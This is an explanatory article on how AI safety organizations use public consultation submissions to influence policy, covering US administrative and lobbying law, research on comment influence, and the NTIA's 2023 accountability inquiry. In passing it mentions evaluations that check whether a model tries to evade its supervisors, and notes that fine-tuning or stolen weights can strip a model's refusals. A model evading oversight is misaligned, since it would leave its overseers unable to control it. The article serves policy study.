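# Public consultation submissions as an influence strategy for AI safety organizations

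## What consultations are and why AI safety organizations answer them

A public consultation is a government's invitation to outsiders to comment in writing before it settles a rule, a strategy or a technical guideline. Anyone may respond, and the government usually publishes the responses, called submissions here, in the consultation's official file, or docket. Governments have long consulted on matters like food labels and power stations, and since the early 2020s they have also consulted on artificial intelligence. AI safety organizations, a small set of nonprofits whose main concern is catastrophic risk from advanced AI, regularly respond to these AI consultations.

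AI safety organizations want governments to place duties on the companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The effect of their submissions is less clear. A submission might change the text of a rule, or it might only earn the organization a reputation for expertise and a few useful contacts, or it might do neither. The effect depends partly on the kind of consultation, because only a few kinds oblige the government to respond.

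### Which consultations oblige a government to answer

The duty is firmest in the United States, in notice-and-comment rulemaking, the procedure by which a federal agency makes a binding rule. Under the *Administrative Procedure Act*, the agency first publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, stating its legal authority and either the proposed terms or a description of the subjects at issue. It then lets interested persons submit written data, views or arguments. After considering the relevant material, it issues the rule with a concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.

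That text doesn't mention a reply, but the Supreme Court said in *Perez v. Mortg. Bankers Ass'n* (2015) that an agency must "consider and respond to significant comments". An agency that ignores a serious objection therefore risks losing in court, so even an unwelcome submission requires some work from it. On this wording, the agency has to answer points of substance, and a thousand copies of the same letter don't give it more points to answer.

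The exemptions are broad, though. The Act exempts interpretative rules and general statements of policy from the notice requirement, and it leaves out military and foreign affairs functions, grants and contracts altogether. A national AI strategy or a voluntary technical guideline binds nobody, and the government can issue either without consulting. Much US AI policy has taken those forms.

When the government does consult on such documents, it generally uses a request for information. An agency issues one earlier than a proposed rule, before drafting anything binding, to ask what it should do or how a technology works. It has no obligation to respond to the submissions. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, lists requests for information alongside listening sessions, focus groups and social media forums as ways to gather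 views on regulatory alternatives.

An agency can hold a consultation while promising respondents very little. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) was published in February on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). It gave the public 37 days to respond, capped each submission at 15 pages, and promised to take the results "into consideration". Respondents also had to state that the government could reuse the contents of their submissions without attribution. That makes influence harder to trace, since an official could copy a whole paragraph without saying where it came from.

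CAISI's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) offered somewhat more. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a unit of the US Commerce Department that was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. It asked how to secure AI agents, systems that can plan and act with little or no human oversight. It promised to consider every relevant submission that arrived on time and to post them all, unedited, in a public docket, but it did not promise to answer them.

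CAISI did publish an analysis of the responses, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, in which Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that these threats hold back adoption. Respondents also wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help organizations share information and promote standards. Peter Cihon, CAISI's named contact for the consultation, co-wrote the analysis, so people responsible for the subject did read the submissions. But CAISI published the analysis by choice, and it had no duty to explain why it accepted one proposal and passed over another. An agency making a binding rule has to give such explanations in response to significant objections.

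Outside the United States, the usual forms are the call for evidence, which gathers facts and opinions early, and the consultation on a draft text, where respondents can ask for changes to particular words. The European Commission, the EU's executive, uses both. Its guidelines commit it to summarizing what it receives, but respondents cannot demand an answer on a particular point. In the UK, ministers often consult by choice. Once they do, the courts expect them to consult while the proposal can still change and to consider the results conscientiously. Under Cabinet Office guidance, the government should publish a response within twelve weeks or explain the delay. Under Australia's Legislation Act 2003, rule-makers must carry out the consultation they think appropriate before making a legislative instrument, but failing to consult does not invalidate the instrument.

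When a consultation is on a draft text, researchers can study the influence of submissions by comparing the draft with the final version, whatever the legal rules on replies. They can't do this with a request for information, because there is no draft to compare.

### Who answers

Some AI safety organizations mainly do research, and they use submissions to show officials work they have already done. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at the University of Oxford, studies how governments and companies could manage advanced AI. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, writes on the security and regulation of frontier models. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests what frontier models can do autonomously, so its submissions to governments about testing draw on its own work.

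Campaign groups start from the outcome they want. The Future of Life Institute organized the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Americans for Responsible Innovation, co-founded by former congressman Brad Carson, presses Congress and federal agencies for AI legislation and safeguards. The Center for AI Safety is harder to classify because it publishes technical research but also organized the one-sentence statement of May 2023, which called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its sister organization, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, does political work.

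Research groups and campaign groups differ in emphasis, since research groups also make recommendations and campaign groups also commission studies. The difference still matters for credibility, because an official who wants to know whether a test works would call METR for different reasons than a group with a petition.

AI companies answer the same consultations. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023. Its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) welcomed CAISI's inquiry about agents and argued that rigorous guidance is more necessary because the field is young and agents remain hard to evaluate. An organization worried about catastrophe could make the same argument. CAISI had particularly invited responses from developers, deployers and computer security researchers, but one of the risks it described, a model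 that pursues misaligned objectives without anyone having tampered with it, is close to the central worry of AI safety organizations.

This overlap makes influence hard to identify. If companies and their critics ask for the same measure and the government adopts it, the outcome alone isn't enough to tell who persuaded whom, or whether officials already intended to adopt it.

### What they ask for

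Four demands recur. They differ in how much they would restrict a company and in who has the power to grant them.

Licensing, the most restrictive option, requires a developer to get government permission before it trains or releases certain models. In September 2023 the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a version in which companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models would register with an independent oversight body and obtain a license from it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had told a Senate hearing in May of that year that he favored a licensing agency. A scheme this broad would ordinarily need an act of Congress, so an agency that receives a submission in favor of licensing may have no power to introduce it.

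An evaluation tests a model for dangerous capabilities or unsafe behavior. A tester might check whether a model gives an untrained person useful help toward making a biological weapon, or whether it tries to evade the people supervising it. The EU's AI Act requires providers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk. These evaluations must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

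Compute reporting is a duty to tell the government about large training runs or computing clusters. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on any model they trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and owners to report any cluster with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at the second threshold, running at its full theoretical speed, would reach the first in 10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters would take longer because they run well below that speed. President Trump revoked the order, and with it the duty to report, on January 20, 2025, as the National Science Foundation recounted when it asked for ideas for the AI Action Plan.

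Incident disclosure means reporting serious AI failures and security breaches, either as a duty or voluntarily. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. This demand requires less change to what a company builds than the other three, but companies may still resist it because a report can expose them to lawsuits and bad press.

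### The legal reason to file

US charities with tax-exempt status under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code can lose it if a substantial part of their work is trying to influence legislation. The IRS, the US tax authority, defines legislation as action by Congress, a state legislature, a local council or a similar body, or by voters in a referendum. The definition excludes actions by executive, judicial and administrative bodies. A charity can therefore ask the Commerce Department for a compute-reporting rule under an existing law without lobbying, even though asking Congress to pass a compute-reporting law would count as lobbying.

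The detailed regulations support this. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* covers charities that have chosen to have their lobbying measured by what they spend on it. In one of its examples, a state passes a law requiring day care providers to hold a license and leaves an agency to write the rules. A week later, an organization sends the agency a letter proposing a full set of rules, which does not count as a lobbying communication. In another example, an organization's president sends a congresswoman a letter asking her to write to an agency about its proposed regulations. That letter is not direct lobbying for tax purposes either, because its subject is a regulation.

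Alliance for Justice, an association that advises US nonprofits on advocacy law, concludes that federal tax law lets charities do as much advocacy on agency rules as they like.

A submission that argues for a new law may count as direct lobbying. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a message to an executive official is direct lobbying if the official may take part in formulating legislation, the message refers to specific legislation and expresses a view on it, and its principal purpose is to influence that legislation. Specific legislation can include a proposal that has not been introduced as a bill. A 15-page submission on testing standards that mentions a bill in passing would seem not to count, since influencing the bill is not its main purpose. A submission that only urges the White House to back a federal licensing act seems much more likely to count.

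Private foundations, which pay for much nonprofit policy work, are taxed on whatever they spend on lobbying, with no allowance for a modest amount. But under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012), a foundation can give a public charity general support without incurring the tax if it does not earmark the money for lobbying, even if the charity later spends the grant on legislative work. A grant for a particular project is also untaxed up to the part of the project's budget that does not go to lobbying. In one example, a charity plans to spend $20,000 of a $200,000 project budget on influencing legislation. A foundation can give $150,000 with no tax, but if it gives the full $200,000, it has made a taxable expenditure of $20,000.

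Submissions about agency rules do not add to that $20,000. A project consisting only of research and such submissions has no lobbying in its budget, so a foundation could pay for all of it. This appeals to funders whose lawyers are nervous about politics, whether or not the submissions change anything. The number of submissions is therefore poor evidence that organizations find them effective.

The Lobbying Disclosure Act, which governs who must register as a lobbyist with Congress, uses a different test. The U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Disclosure Act* text defines lobbying contacts to include oral or written communications to senior officials about rules, executive orders and almost any other government policy. It exempts answers to a Federal Register notice that go to the official it designates, and written comments in a public proceeding. The exemption for written comments was still in the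 U.S. Code, in the same words, as of June 2026.

Whether a message counts as lobbying depends on its subject under tax law, and largely on its channel under the disclosure law. For example, the disclosure law treats every employee of the Executive Office of the President, which includes OSTP, as a "covered" official. If an organization phoned someone at OSTP to argue for including incident disclosure in the AI Action Plan, the call would be a lobbying contact. Sending the same argument as a submission to the address in the notice would not be. The tax rules would treat neither as lobbying so long as the request concerned executive action. Testimony to Congress about a bill, by contrast, can count as lobbying under the tax rules but is not a lobbying contact under the disclosure law.

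| What the organization does | Lobbying under US charity tax law? | Lobbying contact under the Lobbying Disclosure Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Sends an agency a submission on a proposed rule | No | No |
| Meets OSTP staff in private about an executive order | No | Yes |
| Gives a congressional committee uninvited written testimony against a bill | Yes | No |
| Writes to a member of Congress in support of a bill | Yes | Yes |

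Only the submission is exempt from both laws. The exemption is limited, because the disclosure law's broader term, "lobbying activities", includes research and preparation intended, when it is done, for use in lobbying contacts. An organization that writes a submission partly as a briefing paper for private meetings may therefore have to count that work. But it may have nobody who counts as a lobbyist, because the U.S. Senate text excludes anyone who spends less than 20 percent of their time for a client on lobbying over three months.

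The EU does count consultation submissions as attempts to influence its policy. The European Union's *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (2021) names them, along with meetings, position papers and commissioned research, among the activities covered by the Transparency Register, a public list of organizations that make such attempts. The agreement exempts submissions that answer a direct and specific request from an EU institution for facts, data or expertise. METR's answer to an open consultation would therefore be covered, but if the Commission wrote to METR with a technical question, the reply would be exempt. The Secretariat of the Transparency Register (2025) still presented that exemption as current in November 2025.

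Counting an activity does not by itself restrict it, because the agreement leaves each institution to decide which activities to reserve for registered organizations. Registration mostly means publishing information about the organization and accepting a code of conduct. Still, the legal advantage that in Washington a submission has over a meeting largely disappears in Brussels, so an organization that answers consultations there presumably has other reasons for doing so.

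### How people were asked to file, and what it costs

AI safety organizations, or at least people close to them, have also encouraged individuals to respond. In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, opened a docket for public comments on AI accountability. The same day Lucchese (2023) posted an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where people discuss the most effective ways of doing good and often the risks of advanced AI. Lucchese summarized the NTIA's questions, gave the June 12 deadline, and asked readers who knew about AI safety or governance to consider commenting, calling the docket "a notable opportunity to positively inform US policymaking". People could comment under their own names, for an organization or anonymously.

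The replies were hopeful. One reader thought a submission was among the fastest and most direct ways for people in the movement to influence US policy on AI. Another did not know how the NTIA reviewed submissions but suggested that officials might judge an idea's importance by how many submissions mentioned it. Neither offered evidence. Whether a submission is worth writing depends on how officials review it. A hundred short letters repeating one request are worth sending if officials count mentions. But if they look for information they lack, the hundredth letter adds nothing, and one detailed submission from a laboratory that runs evaluations could outweigh the rest.

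By 2025 the tone was less optimistic. Covarrubias (2025), in *Request for Information for a new US AI Action Plan (OSTP RFI)*, warned readers of the same forum that the new administration wanted less oversight and might not be receptive to arguments about safety. Covarrubias argued for responding anyway, citing the "low effort required to submit" and the chance to present safety measures as a help to American leadership in AI.

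Neither appeal estimated that effort in hours, and the consultations give only rough limits. The 2025 request allowed at most 15 pages and made respondents cover all their own expenses. In 2026, CAISI asked 24 lettered questions, gave people 60 days to respond, and marked nine of the questions as priorities for respondents with "limited bandwidth". "Low effort" is a fair description for an organization that has already published on the subject, because it can adapt that work and may need to add little. The description is doubtful for a group that has to produce new test results for its submission, although it may have wanted those results anyway.

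## What statistical studies of submissions lead us to expect

Political scientists have spent about three decades trying to measure how often governments use public submissions. Most of their work concerns notice-and-comment rulemaking in the United States, much of it at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which writes rules on pollution and chemicals. None of the studies below tracks whether an AI safety organization's request led to a result, but they give a rough idea of how often submissions change anything and which kinds of evidence to distrust.

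### The ways a submission could matter

The simplest way for a submission to influence an agency's final document is to give officials information they lack. Suppose METR told an agency that a certain test misses dangerous capabilities when the tester gives the model too little time. If the agency accepted the point, its final document would contain a fact that few other people had supplied. A submission can also offer draft wording, which is easier to trace because two people rarely write the same unusual sentence by chance. The agency and the submitter may both have copied it from a statute or an older standard, though, so a researcher has to look for a common source.

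A submission may instead put a new option on the agenda. The sign of this is that the option appears in the agency's next document but was not in its notice or earlier papers. That is weak evidence if the same idea was also appearing in speeches and draft bills at the time.

Sometimes officials already want a measure and need support from outside government. They can then write that respondents favored it, which may help the measure survive objections from other departments. The final document cites the submission beside a decision that the agency had signaled before the consultation opened. The submission was useful but didn't change anybody's mind, and someone reading only that document would find it hard to tell this apart from persuasion.

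In rulemaking, a submission can also create a record that the agency must answer. Courts long treated the duty to answer as one part of deciding whether a rule was arbitrary, and as Levin (2025) explains, *Perez* was the first case in which the Supreme Court called it a procedural duty in its own right. The trace is a written reply, which may well be a rejection, and occasionally a lawsuit. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, describe research in which organized interests sent in enormous submissions, apparently to fill the record with material for later litigation. Open threats seem to be rare. Libgober and Rashin (2023) read submissions on high-stakes financial rules and found that most simply gave information, according to Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*

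A submission can also introduce an organization to an official, who remembers the name and later invites it to a meeting or an advisory group. This would show up in calendars, invitations and people's recollections but not in the rule, so a study that compares texts will miss it.

### Why getting what you asked for proves little

Many attempts to measure influence rely on preference attainment, which is how closely an outcome matches what a group asked for. A researcher lists the group's requests, reads the final policy, and marks each request as granted, partly granted or refused. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, uses a version of this method. It groups organizations into coalitions with the help of software, then checks by hand, for a random sample of rules, whether each coalition got what it sought.

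The method needs only public documents, and it can detect influence that officials never acknowledge. But a match can have causes other than influence. Officials may have agreed with the request before they read it, or they may have heard the same idea from a company, a senator or a colleague. Organizations can also unintentionally raise their scores by asking for things they expect to get. The method can also understate influence, because a group that stops a weak rule from becoming weaker may score zero.

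An invented example shows how little one match is worth. Suppose an organization asks for incident disclosure, and before seeing the outcome we put the chance that its submission mattered to officials at 20 percent. Suppose officials would adopt the measure 60 percent of the time if the submission mattered and 40 percent of the time if it didn't, since other people want the measure too. In 100 such cases, the submission matters in 20, and officials adopt the measure in 12 of those. It doesn't matter in the other 80, and officials adopt the measure in 32 of them. That makes 44 adoptions, and the submission mattered in 12:

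P(mattered | adopted) = (0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.40) = 0.12 / 0.44 ≈ 0.27

The match raises the probability from 20 percent to about 27 percent. Even that overstates the submission's influence, because at the 40 percent rate officials would have adopted the measure in 8 of the 20 cases anyway. If the submission never prevented an adoption, it changed the outcome in only 4 of the 44 adoptions, or about 9 percent.

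The result depends heavily on how likely the measure was without the submission. The table varies that probability and keeps the other invented numbers fixed.

| Chance of adoption if the submission didn't matter | Probability that it mattered, after a match |
|---|---|
| 60% | 20% |
| 40% | 27% |
| 20% | 43% |
| 5% | 75% |

The success of a popular request is very weak evidence that any one organization influenced the decision. The adoption of an unusual technical detail that only one organization proposed is much stronger evidence, even if the detail is less important.

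Counting more matches adds less evidence than it seems to, because the matches aren't independent. A government that already worried about catastrophic risk would probably adopt most of the organization's requests whether or not the organization had written in. If the government adopted ten requests and we wrongly treated them as independent, the same arithmetic would raise the probability from 20 percent to about 94 percent.

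### How often agencies change their rules

Agencies change rules fairly often after consultations. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of US rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues respondents raised. Respondents who only wanted clearer language got a change more than half the time, while those who wanted a different policy got one significantly less often. Agencies replied in much more detail about a rule's legal foundation than about other matters, but they rarely changed policy in response to legal objections, so a long reply may reflect only legal caution.

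Love (2026) studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, distinguishing between agencies acknowledging a submission and changing the rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) summarizes the study as finding that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to submissions came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited submissions they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that citing a submission helps an agency defend its rule in court while leaving it free to do what it prefers. We can't assume the remaining third shows influence either, since an agency may cite a submission alongside a change it already planned to make.

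Wording shared between a submission and a final rule is stronger evidence of influence. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million submissions and 22,400 final rules from 44 US agencies, covering 2016 to 2026. It used language models to split the rules into single provisions and the submissions into single claims, and then to match them. When a claim matched a provision that the agency had modified after proposing it, the agency had taken wording directly from the submission in 10.8 percent of pairs and had addressed the substance in its own words in another 11.8 percent. For provisions that the agency added after the proposal, the figures were 26 percent and 32 percent.

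These percentages cover only claims that software had already matched to final provisions, so they don't mean that a quarter of all submissions end up in the law. The software made about 494,000 such matches from 13.6 million claims, so fewer than 4 percent of claims can have been matched. Language models then labeled the matches, and when people checked a sample of those labeled as direct borrowing, they confirmed 80 percent.

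The most useful result may be that, in the same data, a submission's wording appeared in the rule 74 percent of the time when the agency's reply expressed agreement with the submission, and 2.6 percent of the time when the reply expressed disagreement. A citation alone is poor evidence, as Love's work shows, but one with explicit agreement is much better. Even then, we don't know what the agency would have done without the submission.

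Fan and Yao studied 70,075 submissions on 36 EPA rulemakings from 2010 to 2022, following individual obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, from the proposed rule to the final one. Twenty-nine of the rulemakings yielded usable obligations, 12,243 in all, and respondents addressed only 684 of them, or 5.6 percent. The EPA revised 69.0 percent of the obligations that five or more submissions addressed, compared with 51.5 percent of the rest.

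Comparing obligations within the same rulemaking gives weaker evidence of influence than the overall gap does. The odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the heavily addressed obligations, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 2.87, so the data are compatible with slightly lower odds, no effect or nearly triple the odds. Part of the overall gap seems to come from differences between rulemakings, as contested rules may both attract more submissions and change more.

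Most of the EPA's revisions fell on obligations that no submission addressed. Fan and Yao mention White House review, internal technical reconsideration, statutory deadlines and the threat of litigation as possible causes. About half of the EPA obligations that drew little or no attention changed between proposal and final rule. This makes the 40 percent chance of adoption without help in the invented example more plausible, although a revision isn't the same as granting somebody's request.

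The exact rates may be unreliable. In the same study, the software classed 27.4 percent of obligations as modified in substance, but this rose to 61.8 percent when it accepted matches only within the same numbered section, because the EPA often renumbers provisions it keeps. The two large studies also differ on new provisions. Fan and Yao found no submission addressing any of the 487 obligations that appeared only in final rules, while Spangher and colleagues found their highest rates of borrowed wording in added provisions. The studies used different methods on different sets of rules, and neither shows which finding is closer to the truth.

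### Whose submissions agencies act on

AI safety organizations are not businesses, and most are not large. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006), the best-known study on this question, analyzed over 30 rules and almost 1,700 submissions from 1994 to 2001. It found that business respondents influenced the content of final rules and that other respondents did not, which should worry AI safety organizations. The influence of business also grew as its share of the submissions rose.

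Earlier studies had found little evidence of a business advantage. The sample is also old, since it ends before agencies began taking submissions through Regulations.gov in 2003. Fan and Yao found that the EPA revised 62.3 percent of the obligations that at least one respondent opposed and 68.3 percent of those that at least one supported, a difference that could be due to chance. This result fits poorly with any simple account in which agencies follow the weight of opinion. The test is rough, because some obligations had both supporters and opponents and a revision can go in either direction.

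The researchers also compared what organizations and individuals got. Among obligations that drew many submissions, organizations supplied most of the submissions on 87 percent of those that the EPA only edited and on 57 percent of those that it changed in substance. This is weak evidence that organizations win small repairs, because the 87 percent is 13 obligations out of 15 and the researchers had to guess from titles which submitters were organizations. The pattern within single rulemakings was again inconclusive.

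Politics outside the agency matters too. *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee 2006) studied 40 rules and 1,444 submissions and found that attention from Congress limited the influence of interest groups, while attention from the president did not. Groups also lobby the White House office that reviews major rules (OIRA). Haeder and Yackee (2015) found that rules lobbied more heavily at OIRA tended to change more, according to *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*, a summary by the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group critical of OIRA. A company that files a submission and also lobbies OIRA could therefore score well on preference attainment even if nobody read the submission.

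According to the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, Maraam Dwidar found that agencies change rules in response to interest groups, especially groups from coalitions whose members are different kinds of organizations. This suggests that an AI safety organization might do better to write jointly with a consumer group and a trade association than with organizations much like itself.

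Sending more copies of the same letter probably does not help much. *Lost in the Flood?* (Balla and colleagues, 2022) studied how agencies respond to mass campaigns of nearly identical submissions. Tran and colleagues cite it as showing that such campaigns have little measurable influence on final rules. In 2023, a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum hoped that officials would judge an idea by the number of submissions mentioning it, and this finding counts against that hope. A campaign could still work indirectly by getting the attention of elected officials who oversee the agency, which *Policy Influence* treats as one of the routes to test.

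Former regulators report similar preferences. In a survey by Topazian and colleagues (2024), described by Tran and colleagues, 115 former EPA regulators said they valued submissions that contained data and technical recommendations. That is encouraging for a group like METR, which has test results to offer. But the survey relies on what regulators remember valuing, and few would tell a researcher that they preferred submissions from powerful companies. An official can also value a submission highly without changing the rule.

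### What respondents put into AI dockets

Tran and colleagues studied public submissions about AI. They searched the Federal Register and kept 40 dockets, from 10 agencies, that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance document. Those dockets held 13,698 submissions. After removing attachments shorter than two pages, duplicates and unreadable files, they had 2,664 left. They used a language model to extract the sources each submission cited and checked its output against documents they had marked up by hand.

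Civil society organizations, which presumably include most AI safety organizations, cited 2.32 times as many sources as businesses did in submissions of equal length (95 percent confidence interval 1.83 to 2.95). Universities (2.40 times the business rate) and government respondents (2.15 times) did not differ significantly from civil society, while individuals cited the least. Civil society organizations cited 3.39 times as many research articles as businesses did. About 42 percent of research citations were to preprints, papers not yet peer reviewed. After the researchers adjusted for length and repeat respondents, no type of respondent relied on preprints significantly more than another.

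Tran and colleagues conclude that civil society organizations act as "honest brokers", meaning that they widen the range of choices before officials. The citation counts don't quite establish this, because a submission can cite forty papers that all support the same position, and the researchers didn't examine how respondents used each source. The counts do show that businesses were not overwhelming officials with research in these dockets, though businesses may have acted differently in meetings.

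Of the 779 respondents in this part of the analysis, 55.8 percent also cited their own organization's work at least once, and 38 of them accounted for 54.8 percent of all self-citations. Those 38 were thirteen civil society organizations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions. Tran and colleagues see a risk that a few organizations could narrow what officials see by repeatedly submitting their own evidence.

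A research group, though, may write a submission precisely in order to cite its own work. An organization that runs evaluations has to cite its own results to supply facts nobody else has, and officials also learn from the citation who produced them. Because a group would cite itself whether it wanted to supply evidence or build a reputation, we can't infer its motive from self-citation.

Neither the main text nor the appendix names any AI safety organization, so the 13 civil society organizations may or may not include METR or GovAI. The category also includes groups with quite different concerns, so its average of 2.32 may not describe AI safety organizations.

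Tran and colleagues did not measure any effect on regulators. They say they don't know what effect the citations had, partly because many of the consultations have not yet led to regulation. They also can't estimate the effect indirectly from how often the government responds, because they included only consultations that had produced a government response.

### How far this applies to requests for information

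AI safety organizations have often answered requests for information, to which some of the numbers above do not apply. The 10.8 percent and 26 percent in the study by Spangher and colleagues can be calculated only when there is a final rule to search. Their data include the NTIA, but those calculations would not count a report or a strategy.

Love's two-thirds figure does not transfer to reports that agencies write after a request for information either. An agency writing such a report has much less to fear from a lawsuit, so it has less reason to cite a submission it means to ignore. A citation in the report could be a better sign that somebody found the submission useful. It could also be a courtesy, or a way to show that the agency consulted widely, and no study covered here tests which explanation is right.

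Officials' preference for data and technical recommendations seems more likely to carry over to requests for information, since it rests on what they find useful and these requests ask for facts. Officials may also be more open at this stage, before they have committed to a draft, but anything they accept must then survive everything that follows, including White House review and the next election. The problem with preference attainment is worse here, because without a draft there is no record of what officials intended before they read the submissions.

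The little direct evidence on AI consultations is discouraging. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared three: an Australian discussion paper on responsible AI (510 submissions), a Colombian roadmap for adopting AI (73), and the NTIA's 2024 request for views on AI models whose weights, the learned numbers that make a model work, are openly available (326). Among other things, they looked for evidence that each government had used the submissions, and they concluded that officials did not appear responsive.

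They were judging whether governments held a real dialogue with their citizens, which is a demanding standard and doesn't measure whether a single expert submission changed a paragraph. About 74 percent of the respondents to the NTIA were individuals, and only 17 of the 326 were nonprofits or charities. A government could fail to hold a real dialogue with nearly all of those individuals and still adopt a technical point from one of the nonprofits or charities.

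## Official reports that cite the submissions

Readers can use footnotes to trace a submission into a government report, even when there is no draft to compare with the final text. In April 2023, for example, the NTIA opened the inquiry into AI accountability that Lucchese urged readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to answer. Several AI safety organizations responded, and the NTIA named them in the notes of the report it published in March 2024. The White House settled much of its own AI policy between those dates, which makes it harder to tell what the submissions changed.

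### The NTIA's inquiry

The NTIA advises the president on telecommunications and information policy and does not regulate AI companies. Its request for comment worked like the requests for information described earlier, because the NTIA proposed no rule and had no duty to answer anyone. The NTIA (2023) said in its notice that it would rely on the submissions, "along with other public engagements", to write a report.

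According to NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), the NTIA's notice contained 34 questions about how to hold people responsible for the harm their AI systems do. The agency mainly asked which policies would help outsiders check a system through audits, assessments and certifications, but it also asked about regulatory requirements "such as audits or licensing". So licensing was on the NTIA's agenda before any submissions arrived. Altman later told the Senate that he supported a licensing agency, while the docket was still open.

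Four days after the June 12 deadline, the NTIA (2023) counted roughly 1,447 submissions. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) attributes about 1,250 submissions to individuals and about 175 to organizations or people writing in an institutional role. Ellen Goodman was the report's principal author and worked on it with NTIA staff. Industry supplied about 48 percent of the institutional submissions (about 84), nonprofit advocacy groups 37 percent (about 65), and academic and other research organizations 15 percent (about 26).

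Imbue's *Where are the good policy ideas?* gives a similar breakdown of 83 companies and industry groups, 76 nonprofits, 27 academic groups and 1,262 individuals. Imbue, an AI company, also responded to the consultation under its earlier name, Generally Intelligent.

Goodman also states that "An NTIA employee read every comment," which partly answers the forum reader who didn't know how the NTIA reviewed submissions. That reader also hoped officials would count mentions, but the most common complaint in the docket had almost no effect on the recommendations. About 47 percent of the individuals, or nearly 600 people, objected to AI developers training on copyrighted work without consent, payment or credit. Goodman acknowledged the complaint but didn't address its merits because the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office were already studying the subject.

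The NTIA didn't rank issues by the number of mentions, which probably helped AI safety organizations, because such a ranking would have put catastrophic risk well down the list. For *The need for trust*, Imbue used a language model to analyze the submissions from individuals and checked the model's answers against those of human readers. Three quarters of the individuals wanted regulation, but they worried about copyright and their own incomes much more often than about uncontrollable systems. Artists made up 21 percent of them, compared with 1.6 percent of the US workforce.

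### What the respondents asked for

The Center for AI Safety made the most ambitious request, which comes close to licensing. According to Goodman's notes, the organization attached a regulatory framework that would require developers of frontier models to be certified for information security, safety culture and technical safety before releasing them.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluations team became METR later in 2023, focused on how to test models. It argued that testing a model only under the conditions its developer intends is not enough, and that evaluators also need "access to fine-tuning and other generally available specialized tools". Fine-tuning is further training that changes how a model behaves. A model that refuses to help with a dangerous task when released may comply after someone fine-tunes it, so testing only the released version could miss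 the danger.

ARC went further, arguing that thieves who stole a model's parameters could run and alter the model without the developer's safeguards, so auditors should have the resources to simulate that access. ARC also pointed to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which places a team inside each major bank in the city, as a model for overseeing AI developers.

GovAI proposed a secure research interface to give researchers access to models without creating new security risks. Researchers could query a model without holding a copy of it, and more trusted researchers would get more access. GovAI wanted to connect the interface to the National AI Research Resource, a planned public pool of computing power and data. It also recommended techniques for analyzing sensitive data without exposing it, and datasheets that describe the data a developer used to train a model.

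Smaller organizations asked for related measures. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, listed risk assessments before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities and third-party audits. The Campaign for AI Safety wanted the law to make AI companies publish their training datasets, the characteristics of their models and the results of evaluations. The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, warned that without regulation across the economy, developers of general-purpose AI might compete by lowering their safety standards.

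Some of the companies asked for rules just as strict. Microsoft proposed licensing requirements for foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products are built on, and for the providers of the infrastructure that runs them. In a separate policy paper, it endorsed a new regulator to issue the licenses. Anthropic recommended mandatory adversarial testing before release and wanted developers to give regulators confidential information about large training runs, which is a form of compute reporting. According to one of Goodman's notes, OpenAI considered a requirement for risk assessments and safeguards before deployment, but according to another, it advocated voluntary commitments on pre-deployment testing and other matters.

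The resistance came largely from business groups and from think tanks that favor limited regulation. The R Street Institute, one such think tank, argued for voluntary measures. The Center for Data Innovation said regulators should focus on the operators who deploy algorithms rather than on the developers, because operators make the most important decisions about an algorithm's effects on society. By that reasoning, a license for developers controls the wrong people. The Center for AI Safety's framework rests on the opposite assumption, that a sufficiently capable model is dangerous before anybody has chosen a use for it. On that assumption, regulators who wait for an operator to misuse the model would act too late.

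Other critics worried more about the timing of a permission requirement than about who it would cover. ADP, a payroll company quoted by Imbue, said the field was young, formal requirements could quickly become obsolete, and prescriptive regulation might slow innovation. This argument is weaker against a certificate that covers security and safety culture than against one that fixes a particular test in law, because tests of AI models go out of date quickly.

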